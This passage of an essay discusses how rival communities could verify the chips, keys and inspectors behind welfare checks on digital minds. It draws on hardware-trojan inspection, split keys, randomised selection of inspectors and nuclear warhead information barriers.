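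The pictures help only if inspectors have a reference to compare them with, because comparing chips with one another won't reveal a trojan that they all share. Under one proposal, the factory would show its secret image to a small committee, which would confirm that a particular photograph matches it. Everyone else could then use that photograph as a reference. If the committee had to be unanimous, a single honest member could block a false reference, but the factory would choose the members.

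An inspector who finds nothing might also be lazy or corrupt, so Flashbots sketches a procedure that doesn't rely on any one of them:

1. Sellers list their chips, inspectors sign up, and buyers register, all in a public record.
2. A random draw assigns chips to inspectors, who publish signed reports.
3. A second inspector re-examines every chip that failed and a random selection of those that passed.
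4. Another random draw assigns the approved chips to buyers.

The final draw stops a maker from sending a doctored chip to one particular victim. This would suit rival communities quite well, because a maker who wanted to favour one of them couldn't know where its chips would end up. Flashbots also suggests slipping known bad chips into the process to catch inspectors who pass everything. The process assumes that inspectors can examine chips without destroying them and with the tamper protection already in place, which they can't yet do thoroughly.

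Laboratories can test whether a chip withstands attack more easily than they can test whether it contains a hidden circuit. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, from the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC, describes tests of OpenTitan with lasers and side-channel measurements. The test kit is public, so a suspicious community could repeat the experiments on its own chips. Good results would show that the samples were hard to break into, but they would not rule out a circuit that stays inactive until triggered.

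### Keys that no maker knows

Even a flawless chip is no use to the keeper if the factory kept a copy of its key. The factory can easily do this under a common method called key injection, in which someone generates the key on another computer and burns it into the chip. Examining the chip under a microscope would not reveal that a copy exists.

Having the chip make its own key is safer. A circuit can generate one from electrical noise, ideally after delivery, when the factory no longer has access to the chip. Alternatively, the key can come from a physically unclonable function like the one in Immler's casing, but built into the chip. Flashbots favours using both, so that an attacker would have to recover two keys.

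A dishonest factory could still try to make either source more predictable. If a 128-bit key contained only 30 bits of real randomness, a computer could find it in about a billion guesses. Such tampering is one of the hardest kinds to detect by infrared inspection.

The keeper also has to know which public key belongs to which chip. If the maker supplies the list, it can include keys generated on a laptop, the fraud that homemade keys were supposed to prevent. The inspectors would therefore have to read and record each chip's key themselves while they had it on the bench. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) proposes combining unclonable keys with open designs, imaging, and circuits that scramble and duplicate their calculations to resist physical attack. It aims for a chip that people could trust without trusting its maker or the cloud company that runs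 it. Most of these techniques exist separately, but nobody has combined them in a processor fast enough to run a digital mind.

Some keys can't live in only one chip. An earlier design for a tamper-responding casing needed a second copy of the key to each resident's saved state, held by someone who doesn't answer to the host. Rivals could share that job by splitting the key. The standard method is easiest to see with a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, and someone draws the line

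y = 7 + 3x

One party receives the point (1, 10), another (2, 13) and a third (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points, follow it back to x = 0 and read off 7. One party alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross x = 0 at any number. Real systems use very large numbers and wrap-around arithmetic, and they replace the line with a curve to require three or more points.

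Requiring more pieces to recover the key makes theft less likely but increases the risk of losing the key. Suppose five parties each hold a piece, and each has a 10% chance of being corrupt and a separate 10% chance of losing its piece. If any three pieces can recover the key, the chance of theft is about 0.9%, and so is the chance that nobody can ever recover it. If all five are required, the chance of theft falls to one in 100,000, but the chance of losing the key rises to 41%. Requiring three of the five is clearly better for residents whose lives depend on the key.

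Flashbots objects that splitting a key only replaces trust in one party with trust that enough members of a committee are honest. Three of the five could also meet in private, reassemble the key and read residents' saved states without the other two ever finding out. Keeping each piece in an enclave that releases it only under agreed conditions would help, particularly if the enclaves came from different makers, since a thief would then need to corrupt the committee or break several brands of chip.

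Rivals could also split the certifying key, so that a new processor counted as genuine only if three of five bodies signed for it. Without help from two others, no body could then certify 10,000 fake processors that existed only as software on a laptop. But the bodies would need a way to examine the chips. Otherwise, they would only be repeating the manufacturer's claim that the chips were genuine.

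### The red light and the green light

Nuclear powers have faced a version of this problem. A treaty may require a country to dismantle warheads, and inspectors need to know that a sealed container holds a real warhead. Radiation measurements could show this, but detailed measurements would also reveal how the weapon works. The answer is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, keeps the data inside and displays only a red or green light.

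Such a device has to satisfy two parties that distrust each other. The host country must be sure that it won't leak secrets through a hidden transmitter or a chip that stores the data for later. The inspectors need to know that the green light is reliable, and that the host hasn't installed a switch that turns it on for an empty box. Each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private and has good reason not to let the other do so. The host also won't let the inspectors take the device home after it has measured a warhead, because it might still contain secrets.

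A welfare check faces the same pair of demands, with the community in the position of the host country.

Governments have built these barriers and used them on real material. In August 2000, scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors a system that measured a plutonium component from an American weapon and reported only whether it met agreed criteria, such as containing more than a minimum mass. From 2007, Britain and Norway jointly designed a portable version, so neither had to accept a device the other had designed in secret.

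Even if the parties design the unit together, one side could tamper with the finished hardware. The usual remedy is to build several identical units. With ten, for example, the parties draw lots for the one they will use, and the inspectors take the other nine apart. If the inspectors can recognise tampering, a host that tampered with one unit would have a 90% chance of being caught, and a host that tampered with two would certainly be caught. The host could claim some of the spares and search them for transmitters.

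Tampering is hard to recognise in a modern processor, which contains billions of transistors. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University published a design for an information barrier built around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that powered the Apple II home computer. A chip from that time is very unlikely to contain a backdoor for cheating in a warhead inspection, because its designers could not have planned for an inspection more than 40 years later. Kütt and Glaser's working prototype recorded gamma rays from an object and compared the pattern with a stored template. They demonstrated it with laboratory radiation sources, not warheads.

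Someone could make a fake 6502 today with a trojan inside, but the trojan would be hard to hide. The original has only about 3,500 transistors, with features thousands of nanometres across, and hobbyists have photographed the whole chip and reconstructed its circuits. But on the most advanced chips, neighbouring gates are about 45 nanometres apart.

The same reasoning would apply to digital minds, because nobody was designing chips with welfare checks in mind in 1975. But a 6502 can directly address only 65,536 bytes of memory, and a mind the size of GLM-5.1 would need about 11 million times as much, so an old processor couldn't run the check. It could do the last and simplest step, which is to collect the verdicts from three modern machines, check whether enough of them agree, and switch on a light. That would remove one opportunity to cheat, but the larger ones would remain.

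Warhead inspections also differ from welfare checks because the inspectors stand beside the device while it works, and the measurement is over within hours. A welfare check would run for decades in a building where the host was alone with the 1975 computer and could rewire the light. Vintage hardware would be more useful at a meeting place that several communities guarded together, where each could bring encrypted copies of its residents' states for checking. The keeper would still need some assurance that each community had brought copies of all its residents and hadn't altered them on the way.

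### Who chooses the inspectors?

All of these arrangements let rivals place less trust in a chip maker, but require them to trust someone else as well. Gloria Z points out that letting an auditor into a factory only transfers the trust to the auditor. Somebody must choose the three makers, appoint the inspectors, decide who holds the pieces of a key, and replace any of them who die, go bankrupt or turn out to be corrupt.

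Rival communities can make some of these decisions at random. For example, three communities could pick one of ten inspectors, numbered 0 to 9, by each secretly choosing a digit and publishing a cryptographic commitment to it, which hides the digit but prevents any later change. They then all reveal their digits, add them up and use the last digit of the total. If they chose 4, 9 and 5, the sum is 18, so they pick inspector 8. The result is fair as long as one community chooses its digit at random, even if the other two conspire. The last community to reveal could work out the result first and refuse to reveal if it disliked it, so the communities would have to agree on a penalty for refusing.

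Someone still has to decide who is eligible for the lottery. Flashbots wants inspectors from different countries and different kinds of institution, including universities, charities and companies, possibly with a committee to approve them. It leaves the governing rules, including what happens after an inspector reports a trojan, to future work. Rivals would probably disagree most about those rules. If every community had a veto over inspectors, an abusive one would reject anybody competent. If a majority could replace inspectors, a majority of abusive communities could appoint their friends, and a majority of decent ones could use the inspectors to harass a minority whose customs they disliked.

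Giving each community an inspector whom the others can't remove would avoid both outcomes. If a pass required every inspector's signature, no coalition could certify a false result while one inspector remained honest. But any inspector could withhold a signature out of spite, so a missing signature would have to mean that a community is unverified, not that it failed. Someone would still have to decide who appoints the inspector for a community whose residents and leaders disagree. If the leaders choose, the residents most in need of protection have no say. Letting the residents vote doesn't solve this if their host can edit them, because it can then decide how they vote.
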